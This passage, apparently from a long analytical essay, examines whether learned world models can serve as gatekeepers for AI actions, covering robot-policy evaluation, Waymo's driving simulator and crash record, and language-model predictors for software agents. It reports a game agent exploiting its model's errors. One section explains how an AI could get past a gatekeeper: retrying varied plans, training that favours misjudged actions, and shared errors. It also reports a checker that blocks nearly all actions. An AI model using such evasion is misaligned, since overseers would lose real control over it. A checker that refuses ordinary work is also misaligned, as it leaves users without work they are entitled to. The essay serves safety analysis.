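predicted success rate = 0.919 × simulator's success rate + 0.087

A policy that always failed in the simulator would thus appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The overestimate shrinks as policies improve and is less than one percentage point for a policy that always succeeds. The correlation was still 0.86. In Parker's terms, such a model might be adequate for choosing between policies but not for deciding whether to let one act.

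These policies also fail far more often than would be acceptable in a dangerous setting. An error of 2.4 percentage points hardly matters for a robot that fails half the time, but it is 24 times the failure rate of a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts. Ninety sessions would be too few to detect such an error, since a policy that never failed in them could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

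### Invented successes

Averages also hide errors that cancel out. In the 240 simulator runs that Li and colleagues used, the policies succeeded 96 times and failed 144 times. The two models judged the runs as follows:

| | DreamTrue | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|
| Success predicted, run succeeded | 85 | 83 |
| Success predicted, run failed | 12 | 26 |
| Failure predicted, run succeeded | 11 | 13 |
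| Failure predicted, run failed | 132 | 118 |

DreamTrue predicted 97 successes when there were 96, so its overall bias was only 0.4 points. Yet 23 of its 240 verdicts were wrong.

A gatekeeper that allowed only the runs for which DreamTrue predicted success would block 11 harmless runs, wasting time, and allow 12 runs that fail, about one in eight of those it allowed. It would still be much better than no check, because 60% of all the runs failed. But if a failure meant a chemical spill instead of a dropped shoe, only the 12 failures it allowed would matter.

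Yin and colleagues found that the most common error in the models they compared with their own was showing a failed action as a success, which they trace to the training data. People who record robot demonstrations usually keep the successful ones, so the data contain many examples of a gripper closing around a cup and lifting it, and few of one closing beside it. When a gripper misses by a centimetre, the model tends to generate what usually came next in its data, and the cup rises anyway. A world model used as a gatekeeper for other systems could have the same problem, since logs of routine work mostly show actions that went well.

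Yin and colleagues responded by recording more failures. They had a vision-language model propose tasks to a robot, sometimes in odd wording, and let the robot attempt them unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. A world model trained on six hours of this play generated video of missed grasps that was about 18% closer to reality, by a standard measure of visual difference, than video from a model trained on six hours of human demonstrations. For successful runs, the improvement was only about 2%. Yin and colleagues say their model still produces some hallucinations, and that extending it beyond a controlled laboratory remains an open challenge.

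Instead of collecting new failures, HF-WM and DreamTrue altered the actions in existing recordings, for example by moving the gripper's end point or opening it too early, and generated videos of what would follow. Because no recording shows the true outcome of an altered action, an automated judge scored each video for visible faults, such as a cup hanging in the air after the gripper lets go, and further training favoured videos without them. Li and colleagues then had people examine DreamTrue's videos for 160 altered actions. They found implausible interactions in 48% of the videos before this training and 6% after it.

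A judge of this kind can reject impossible outcomes but cannot tell which of several possible ones is true. If the gripper holds a cup by its rim, the cup may slip or stay, and a video of either outcome would look right. Weather forecasters have the same problem when they check a forecast for physical realism, but they see the actual weather the next day. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reward plausible but wrong interactions when something blocks the camera's view.

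### The agent that stopped the monsters from firing

None of the policies in these tests was trained in the model used to evaluate it. Training a policy inside a learned model is riskier, as David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They used VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Their agent could move left or right to dodge fireballs from monsters at the far end of a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the game.

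Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers from the current ones and the agent's move, and to predict whether the agent would die. They trained the agent entirely on these predictions, then ran it in the real game.

The model gave a range of possible next states with a probability for each, and the program drew one at random. A setting called temperature controlled how random the draw was. The agents' average scores, with standard deviations, were:

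| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent got an almost perfect score in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. It had found ways of moving that kept monsters from firing in the model but not in the real game. In the model, it could even make a fireball vanish while it was forming.

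More randomness made this trick unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the agent scored higher in the game than in the model. At higher temperatures, the model became so erratic that the agent learned less. Choosing among the five agents by their scores in the model would have meant picking the one that did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the agents in the real game to find the best temperature.

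Unlike a real player, the agent could also see the internal memory of the network that generated the game, so it could learn which states of that memory kept the monsters quiet. But the training procedure used only the agent's final scores. It tried many variants of the agent, kept the ones that scored well and varied them again.

### Why the best-looking action is overrated

An optimiser can choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them, which researchers call model exploitation. This can happen even when the model is not badly flawed. Suppose a model rates 1,000 equally good actions, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. The action with the highest rating is the one with the largest error in its favour, and on average that error is about 3.2 standard deviations.

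If all 1,000 actions would succeed 50% of the time and the model's typical error is five percentage points, the best-looking action will appear to succeed about 66% of the time. The average error over the 1,000 actions is close to zero, so a test on randomly chosen actions would not reveal the problem. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of actions searched, from about 1.0 standard deviation of the model's error for the best of four to 2.5 for the best of 100 and 4.9 for the best of a million.

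Choosing actions by the model's ratings can still help when the actions differ in true quality. If true quality varies as much as the model's errors do, the best-rated of 1,000 actions will have a rating about 4.6 standard deviations of true quality above the average. The action will actually be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, and its rating will overstate its quality by about the same amount. That is good enough for a developer who wants an improvement, but not for an operator who relies on the rating to rule out an accident.

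Tu and colleagues tried a small search of this kind on 90 simulated tasks. At each decision, a policy proposed four candidate actions, HF-WM predicted what each would lead to, and another program picked the most promising prediction. The success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%, which is an increase from 25 successes to 27 if each task was run once.

Errors are usually larger for unfamiliar actions, which makes exploitation worse. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 equally good actions resemble the training data and have a typical error of 1, while ten are unfamiliar and have a typical error of 10. The highest-rated action will be one of those ten about 99 times in 100, and its rating will be about 15 too high on average, although the typical error over all 1,000 actions is only 1.4. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the model's error on the action an optimiser picks, because the search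 leads it to actions for which the model is least reliable.

### What later work did about it

One way to limit the build-up of errors is to keep the imagined runs short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) did this in *When to Trust Your Model*, starting each run from a state recorded in the real environment. Short runs do not help much when the harm comes late, and short approval periods for a gatekeeper's AI have the same limitation.

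Another remedy is to steer the optimiser away from actions whose outcomes the model cannot predict reliably. In *MOPO* (2020), Yu, Thomas and colleagues trained several models on one record and subtracted a penalty from each action's rating according to how uncertain the models' predictions were. In the example of the 1,000 actions, a large enough penalty would keep the ten unfamiliar ones from being chosen. The method depends on the models being uncertain where they are wrong, but the weather model trained without major hurricanes gave no sign of trouble when it forecast one too weak.

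Developers can also run the improved policy in the real world, record where it fails and retrain the model on the results. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating this cycle for harder problems. It works in a game or on a laboratory table, where failures do little harm, but on a power grid each cycle might cause a blackout.

Policies can still exploit errors in current video models. Yin and colleagues took robot policies that had learned from at most ten demonstrations and trained them further inside their model, which raised success rates on the real robot by up to 65%. When they did the same in a model built from human demonstrations, the policy exploited failures that the model had misjudged, training became unstable, and real success rates fell.

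Even with a good model, long training could make a policy worse. Small errors about depth or contact change which attempts succeed in the model, and the policy gradually adapts to those errors. Yin and colleagues recommend stopping training early, based on real trials, or keeping the policy close to its original version. Like Ha and Schmidhuber, they found that some randomness in the model's predictions helped.

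More encouragingly, they also report that some policies still worked on the real robot despite learning nonsensical behaviour that scored well in the model. They guess that this behaviour did little harm because it belonged to situations that never arose in reality. That would not reassure the operator of a gatekeeper, since an AI's exploit could be a single action in a situation that does arise.

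The correlation of 0.877 came from policies that had learned from human demonstrations and had not trained inside the model. It is evidence about such policies, and it would not apply to a policy that had trained in the model for a week.

### When the AI cannot see the gatekeeper's model

The VizDoom agent trained directly against its world model, but an AI checked by a gatekeeper might have no access to the gatekeeper's model, in which case it would not inevitably exploit the model's errors. If the AI chose each action without regard to those errors, the check would resemble an ordinary test. The gatekeeper's error rate on that AI's past actions would then be a fair guide to the rate on its future actions, as long as the AI and its surroundings stayed the same.

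Even without seeing the model, the AI can keep varying a blocked plan until one version passes. The model makes much the same errors on similar plans, so this would probably take more attempts than if the errors were independent. An operator can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts and having a person investigate repeated refusals.

Training can find actions that get past the gatekeeper even if the AI never makes a second attempt. If developers train an AI with the gatekeeper in place, and blocked actions earn no reward, training will favour whatever passes, including both the harmless actions developers want and harmful ones that the model misjudges. The procedure that trained the VizDoom agent also used only scores. Developers could avoid rewarding these misjudged actions by keeping the gatekeeper out of training, but then the AI would not learn to propose acceptable actions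 and the gatekeeper would block more of its proposals.

An AI that plans ahead has to predict the results of its own actions. If it learned to do so from the same records as the gatekeeper, it can exploit the gatekeeper's errors without any contact between the two systems. Suppose the AI picks the action it rates highest among 1,000 equally good ones, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the gatekeeper's. The AI will overrate that action by about 3.2 standard deviations, and the gatekeeper will overrate it by about 1.6. If the correlation were 1, the gatekeeper would provide no check on the AI's errors.

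In the study by Li and colleagues, the policies and the world model shared this kind of background, since both learned from RoboTwin, the simulator used for the test. The 12 invented successes already reflect any errors the policies and the model shared. A policy trained on other data might produce more or fewer invented successes, so the operator would have to measure the rate again each time the policy changed.

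If a model were sound, an optimiser could not find a harmful action that it clears. None of these video models is sound, and their developers do not claim that they are. The most useful test of a learned model without that guarantee would be to have people and AI systems search for harmful actions that it clears, and to report how many attempts they needed along with the average error.

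## Simulated traffic as evidence for driverless cars

A car can't be allowed to hit pedestrians to test a world model, as a laboratory robot can be allowed to drop cups. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, therefore tests its driving software over tens of billions of simulated miles. It also has about 4,000 cars on American streets, which by the end of June 2026 had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. City streets are an open environment because they are full of people who react to the car. Waymo's simulated and real miles are probably the best available test of how closely a world model of such an environment can match the record that weather forecasters rely on.

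### What the Waymo World Model generates

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates the camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) that its car would record in a given scene. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that learned from an extremely large and varied set of videos. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to produce it. Waymo aims to simulate situations that its own cars have never met.

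Engineers can change a scene in three ways:

- Driving input sends the car along a different path. If the car gave way on a real trip, engineers can simulate what would have happened had it gone ahead.
- Layout control changes the roads, the traffic lights, and the positions and behaviour of other road users.
- Text changes the weather or the time of day, or describes a wholly invented scene.

The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same place. Image quality is hard to maintain as a scene gets longer, so Waymo made a more efficient version for long scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane.

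Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes two main uses of simulation. The first is to train the driving software, which receives rewards and penalties for its actions in the simulator. This is the use most open to model exploitation. The second is to test corrections. When a program called the Critic flags poor driving on real trips, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the software on them. The revised software then has to pass simulated tests and a safety review before it is used on the road.

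The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, and it does save effort, but it also makes shared mistakes more likely. If the common model wrongly predicts how cyclists behave at junctions, the simulator may generate cyclists who behave as the driving software predicts, and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* warns that without a discerning Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". The Genie 3 training may make the newer world model's errors more independent, but Waymo has not said how much the two models share.

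The car also has something close to a gatekeeper, a separate safety layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws and can overrule the software. Waymo does not describe this layer as using generated video of the future.

Waymo illustrated its announcement with clips and called the results hyper-realistic. Neither the announcement nor its two longer posts give figures for how often simulated road users do what real ones did, how often a failure in simulation would also happen on the road, or how quickly accuracy declines as a scene goes on. Waymo may have such figures internally. It has published its cars' crash record in detail, with files that let outsiders repeat the calculations. That record is evidence about the driving software, but it would be evidence about the simulator only if Waymo also published the simulator's predictions.

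### Tornadoes and rain

Waymo's example clips include a tornado, a raging fire, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. A simulator is most useful for scenes like these, because no fleet will meet enough of them to learn from. Its accuracy is also hardest to check in these scenes, because there are too few real recordings to compare with the simulated ones.

Genie 3 has probably learned from videos of tornadoes, so a tornado it simulates may look right. But a test of the driving software depends on other things, such as how lidar pulses reflect off flying debris, how gusts push the car and how frightened drivers react. Few tornado videos would show any of this from a car's position.

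The record for rain is much better. At some test tracks, sprinklers rain on a car's sensors. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares this artificial rain with about 10,000 samples of the size and speed of real raindrops. It also cites measurements at the CARISSMA test site, where a setting of 50 mm an hour delivered only about 31 mm. A car that passed a test at that setting had coped with much lighter rain than the setting indicated. Engineers could find the error because rain is common and instruments can measure it.

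A simulated tornado can still be useful for finding faults. If the car makes an obvious mistake, such as driving towards the funnel, engineers can examine the decision and fix it, even if the simulated wind is crude. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it may result from an error in the simulation, and a gatekeeper would be relying on passes.

### Simulators that are gentler or harsher than the road

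Engineers call the difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can make a test misleading. If the simulator is easier than real driving, it gives false confidence, because failures that would happen on the road do not appear. If it is harder, it gives false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator. Engineers eventually discover false alarms when they try to reproduce them, but they don't look for failures that never appeared in the simulator.

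Showing that a simulator matches the road is hard even for fairly common events. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives a worked example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The testers accept a difference of up to 2 percentage points. The measured difference is 1.15 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.9 points, so the true difference could be larger than they allow. With the same measured rates, they would need about 4,200 road scenarios instead of 500 to rule that out. A tolerance of 2 points is also too wide for fatal crashes, which happen in far fewer than 2% of scenarios.

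Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap. About three-quarters tried to reduce it, mostly by making scenes, road users or sensor readings more realistic. Only 61 measured more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. The reviewers warn that a more realistic simulator does not necessarily give the same results as road tests.

To find where the gap comes from, an earlier experiment by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the same scenarios in simulation. The fully simulated car varied less from run to run than the real one, because its motors and wheels behaved ideally. Driving the real car on simulated images made the motion realistic, but the errors in what the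 car perceived remained. Inserting virtual obstacles into real camera images came closest to reality and reproduced the real failures. Perception therefore mattered more than motion, which is relevant to the Waymo World Model because it generates sensor images. However, the obstacles stood still, so the experiment did not test how the car responds to moving road users, the hardest part of traffic.

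Real drivers react to the car, but the simplest simulation replays recorded traffic, which Waymo calls "completely indifferent to your actions". If the simulated car brakes where the original did not, the recorded driver behind cannot slow down in response and hits it, producing a false alarm. A simulator with responsive traffic removes these false alarms, but it needs a model of how people react. If the simulated driver behind always brakes in time, sudden braking will look safer than it is.

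Such errors also feed back into the rest of the scene. For example, the car brakes, the simulated driver behind it swerves, a third driver moves over, and the car then responds to a situation that might never have arisen in real traffic.

People's reactions may also depend on how the car drives. A new version of the software that leaves smaller gaps will meet drivers who behave differently from those in the record. Waymo's crash data suggest that this matters, although they do not show who hit whom. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injuries in collisions at intersections but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions, which now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

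### Collisions that the model leaves out

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how often published driving models miss real crashes. Like robot demonstrations, recorded driving mostly ends well, so a model learns little about failures from it.

The researchers took 100 dashcam videos that ended in a crash involving the camera car. They gave each model one frame from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took, then checked whether the generated video showed a collision. When the frame came from half a second before the impact, Vista, a widely used model, generated a collision in 9% of the scenes, and GEM did in 12%. Extending both vehicles' paths in a straight line would probably have predicted many of these crashes.

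In the generated videos, a van faded from view or a car ahead sped up just in time. Most often, the camera car itself slowed down or left its assigned path. That last error defeats the purpose of the test, which is to find out what would happen if the car did not slow down.

The researchers trained their own model on ordinary driving and on real crash videos, and it generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. On collision-free clips from the same dashcam collection, it wrongly generated a crash in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On ordinary city driving, no model did so in more than 1% of cases.

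Even a 1% false-alarm rate could overwhelm a gatekeeper. Suppose one traffic situation in 10,000 is about to end in a crash. Out of a million situations, the model would flag 86 of the 100 that were about to end in a crash. It would also raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

The model's crash rate cannot be used as the probability of a real crash, because 6,194 of its 15,639 distinct training clips showed crashes, a far higher share than in driving on any road. To correct this bias, developers would need a representative sample of dangerous moments, including those that ended without a crash.

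The study included a small real-world test. A van approached a dummy pedestrian on a wheeled cart in six trials, and each model had to choose between driving on and braking. A choice counted as correct if it matched the human safety driver's. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista was always right and the new model was right 90% of the time; its three errors were all braking too early. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model always chose to brake, while Vista did so only 30% of the time. With 30 decisions in each stage, the difference is large enough to be real, but the dummy could not react to the van as a pedestrian might, for example by stepping back.

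### Five levels of evidence

Engineers normally use a trusted simulator to judge untrusted software. With a learned world model the simulator also has to earn trust, as Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out. They propose five levels of checks, adapted from the approval of conventional simulators, and a model may claim a level only if it has passed those below it:

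- L0: the generated video looks realistic and stays coherent over time. This alone gives no reason to believe a test result.
- L1: different actions by the car lead to correspondingly different videos.
- L2: the developers declare the conditions and the length of time for which the model's reactions hold, and check those reactions against real behaviour. The model must detect requests outside these limits and refuse them.
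- L3: when something goes wrong at or beyond the limits, testers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software was at fault. This requires data on real failures.
- L4: within the limits, success in simulation goes with success on the road, shown by a measured correlation. Only then does a test result count as evidence of safety.

They tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Each model was given 400 paths to follow, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as starting, stopping or following a curve. A separate program then estimated the car's path from the generated video. On real video, this program's estimates were off by 0.77 metres on average.

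| Level | Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| L0 | The same, with more weight on motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| L1 | Manoeuvre matched the command (12.5% by chance) | 33% | 54% |
| L1 | Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| L1 | Ended within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| L2 | Longest time with average error under half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

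Vista's video looked better than Epona's, but Vista followed commands less well, so a developer who chose by appearance would have picked the worse simulator. A comparison of only two models does not show how often the better-looking one follows commands less well, but the result is consistent with the crash test, in which Vista's car often did not follow its given path.

Neither model did well enough to be used for much testing. At 30 miles an hour a car covers about 43 metres in 3.2 seconds, so many conflicts would have only just begun when the scene ended. The half-lane limit also applies only to the average over all clips, and many clips strayed further.

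The L2 figures show how long the generated car stayed near its assigned path, but do not compare its behaviour with that of real traffic. Oefinger and colleagues did not test whether the models could recognise unfamiliar situations or attempt L3 or L4. They explain that more computing power would not help with those levels, which need real-world data.

The comparison with real behaviour at L2 and the correlation with real outcomes at L4 correspond to a weather centre's scoring. Nobody has yet applied either check to Vista or Epona under this scheme. L0 resembles the check that forecasts have realistic statistics, which ECMWF treats as a supplement to scoring. L1, which tests responses to commands, has no counterpart in routine forecasting because forecasters don't control the atmosphere.

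The L4 check is also weaker than a weather centre's check because a high correlation does not guarantee correct failure rates, as in the example of the five robot policies.

The scheme is stricter than weather services in one respect. ECMWF's learned model still issues forecasts when the weather is unfamiliar, so under a strict reading it would fail L2, even though it has years of the kind of scores required for L4. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the levels are in the right order. A long record of success on the road might reasonably count as some evidence for trusting a driving model, even without a working alarm for unfamiliar situations.

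On the published evidence, the Waymo World Model has reached only L0. The clips show it responding to driving input, but Waymo has not reported how accurately it responds.

### How many miles a rare harm takes

Simulation would matter less if driving could settle the question, but the worst harms are too rare. Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash on every mile, independently of the others, and drives n miles without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives the record a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

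(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Road crashes kill about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. 3/n falls to that rate when n is about 275 million miles without a death, a figure that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2016. Driving that far without a death would show only that the car is probably no deadlier than the average human driver. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in its latest quarter, and at that pace it would take about 44 years to drive 8.8 billion.

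Simulation offers a way round this by splitting the rate of harm into two parts:

harm per mile = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often per mile the car meets situation i, and pᵢ is the chance that such a meeting ends in harm. Suppose a car meets a wrong-way driver once in a million miles. Showing that fewer than one such meeting in 1,000 ends in a crash would take 3,000 meetings without a crash, or three billion miles on the road. In a simulator it takes 3,000 runs. Road driving is then needed only to estimate fᵢ, which takes far fewer miles.

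This is the strongest argument for simulated testing, and the method does remove most of the sampling error. But the estimate of p is only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulated wrong-way driver swerves back more often than real ones do, three million runs will produce a precise but wrong estimate. The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate.

Waymo has used simulation in a similar way to study fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, reconstructing each crash and replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The first result is easy to believe because alcohol cannot impair software. The second depends on the car's evasive action and on how the other driver would have responded to it, which cannot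 be learned from a crash report.

### What 271 million miles show

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same areas, with the human rates adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The death rate is the national figure, which includes motorways and is only a rough guide.

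| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers over 271 million miles | Waymo | Miles needed without one to match the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | about 1,024 | about 183 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | 1.61 | about 437 | about 80 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | about 58 | about 3 | 14 million |
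| Death | 0.0109 | about 3 | at least 1 | 275 million |

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. These differences are too large to be luck. Even for serious injuries, Waymo's three crashes are compatible with a true average of up to about nine, still well below the human benchmark of 58.

For deaths, 271 million miles is close to the 275 million that RAND calculated, but the record includes a fatality. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one from the federal crash files. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car hit him and drove off. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths in which the surviving driver was not at fault. Drivers with the national average death rate would have one death or none over the same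 distance about one time in five. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare deaths and does not report them separately.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the results on common crashes. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, but its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher.

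Critics object more to the conclusions people draw from the counts than to the counts themselves. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing new, heavily equipped cars with a population that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. It also quotes Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that summary figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, considers current crash data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion.

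The comparison covers city streets in five areas with hardly any snow. It excludes motorways, where Waymo paused its service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. It also pools every version of the software. Unlike ECMWF, Waymo can't test a new version on a past year, because the other drivers would have reacted differently to it.

After a software update, fleet data would therefore reveal an increase in common harms sooner than an increase in rare ones. Waymo has about 2.6 injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, the increase would probably be clear within about a month. Serious crashes happen about twice a year, so a doubling would take three or four years to distinguish from chance, and by then the software would have changed many times. These estimates assume that crashes are independent, but a fault in shared software could affect every car on the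 same day.

The fleet could supply something even closer to daily weather scores. The driving software has to predict what nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will do, and within seconds its sensors record what they did. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, 271 million miles amounts to about 65 billion seconds of these outcomes. Most of these seconds repeat one another, as neighbouring points on a weather map do, but they would still be enough to score a world model on ordinary traffic every day and to check its calibration. Waymo has published no such scores for its simulator.

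Even those scores would provide little evidence about the seconds before a serious crash, because a careful driver seldom gets into that situation. Fleet driving thus gives everyday traffic, near misses and minor injuries a record comparable to the one for weather models. For serious injuries, it yields a reliable average over several years and many versions of the software. Deaths are still too few to judge, and the fleet has no record of a tornado on a motorway.

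## Predicting what a software agent's action will do

A software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it click on web pages, run commands, edit files and change company records. Its mistakes take effect immediately, often with no one watching. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists software engineering, healthcare and customer service among the fields where such agents already work. Typical harms would be a faulty software release or an unauthorised payment.

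Some actions look safe when an agent proposes them but cause harm later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a programming project running. The quickest fix is to change the version of Python installed on the computer. The project then runs, but operating system services that depended on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the whole system.

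### How a language model can act as a world model

In software, most of an agent's input is text, such as the structure of a web page, a list of files or the output of a command. A language model can therefore predict the next state the way it continues any other text. Its training data also includes many manuals, programs and error reports, so it can roughly predict what a delete command will do before anyone trains it for this task.

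SafePred shows how such a check works. Before each action, a predictor receives:

- the agent's task and current plan;
- a text description of the screen;
- the proposed action and up to seven earlier steps;
- the safety rules.

The predictor, a language model, describes what the screen will show next and how the action may affect the task later, for example by creating an irreversible problem. It also lists any rules the action would break, and a fixed formula turns this list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives the explanation and has to propose a different action. This resembles a gatekeeper, except that one language model both predicts the outcome and judges it, and nothing is proved.

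Other developers train a model specially for prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces a single language model trained to simulate seven kinds of environment, including websites, Android phones and the command line.

### A deletion with a hidden side effect

Suppose an agent has to clear out the records of contractors who have left a company. It opens the record of one who left in March and proposes to delete it. The predictor takes in a screen with the contractor's name, the end date and a delete button, and predicts that the record will disappear from the list and a confirmation message will appear. No rule forbids deleting such records, so the action goes ahead, and the next screen is exactly as predicted.

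Years ago, however, someone set the company's system to disable any automated account whose owner no longer exists. The contractor owned the account that runs the nightly backup. The backups stop that night without an error message, and the company finds out weeks later, when a disk fails.

The prediction would count as correct if scored against the next screen. The rule that caused the harm was not on the page, so the predictor could not have used it.

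*World of Workflows* (2026) tested leading language models on an imitation company system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows. The models consistently failed to predict the hidden chains of effects their actions set off, so they broke constraints without any sign that they had.

Giving the predictor more information would help, but *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the full state of a real system may be too large to fit into one prompt. A fixed selection of that state can leave out the record that matters. In the example, someone would have had to think to look up the accounts the contractor owned.

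A prediction can also omit a visible fact that should decide whether the agent acts. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install an update from an unverified source. The prediction that the update will install successfully is correct, but it doesn't mention that the source is unverified, which is the reason not to install it. In the study, people judged 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten models to be plausible.

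Hu and colleagues also tested whether models could choose correctly between carrying out an action, asking the user and blocking it. One model let through only 0.08% of the actions it should have stopped or queried. But it blocked almost everything, and never asked the user when it should have. Such a model would score well on safety but be nearly useless to the person whose work it checked.

### Accuracy over one step and several

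In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models predicted the next state word for word in five text environments. They compared large general models with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that they trained on at least tens of thousands of recorded runs for each environment.

The researchers also tested longer sequences by having an agent work through a whole task inside the trained model's predictions, then replaying its actions in the real environment. The last column of the table shows the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment.

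| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training | Share of success kept in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventure (TextWorld) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| Calls to online tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

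Training on records of the particular environment mattered more than model size, although today's general models may do better than those of 2025. Accuracy was lowest in the two open-ended environments, the online shop and the online tools. This comparison leaves out the text adventure, where exact matching is too strict because several wordings can describe the same state.

If a predictor is right 79% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right about 10% of the time. The replays in the online shop still kept two-thirds of the success rate, so many of the errors probably did not affect the task. For example, a wrong product description far down a page does not matter if the shopper never reads it. A safety check cannot assume that errors are harmless, because the one wrong line might be the address a file is being sent to.

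Accuracy falls further when other people act too. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested models on Diplomacy, a board game in which all players submit their orders at the same time. Most models almost never predicted the exact board five steps ahead. Training reduced the build-up of errors, but every model lost much of its accuracy when it also had to anticipate the other players.

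A shared company system has the same difficulty, since a colleague may be editing the file that an agent is about to replace. This also affects comparisons between actions, because if the model predicts that the colleague will do one thing when the agent acts and another when it waits, part of the predicted difference does not come from the agent's action.

The most important measure of a predictor used as a safety check is the share of dangerous actions it recognises. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven models on recorded runs of digital workflows and simulated household tasks. They found that a model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risks. For example, if 50 of 1,000 actions break a rule, a predictor that catches 20 of them and raises ten false alarms is right about 96% of all actions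 but misses 60% of the dangerous ones.

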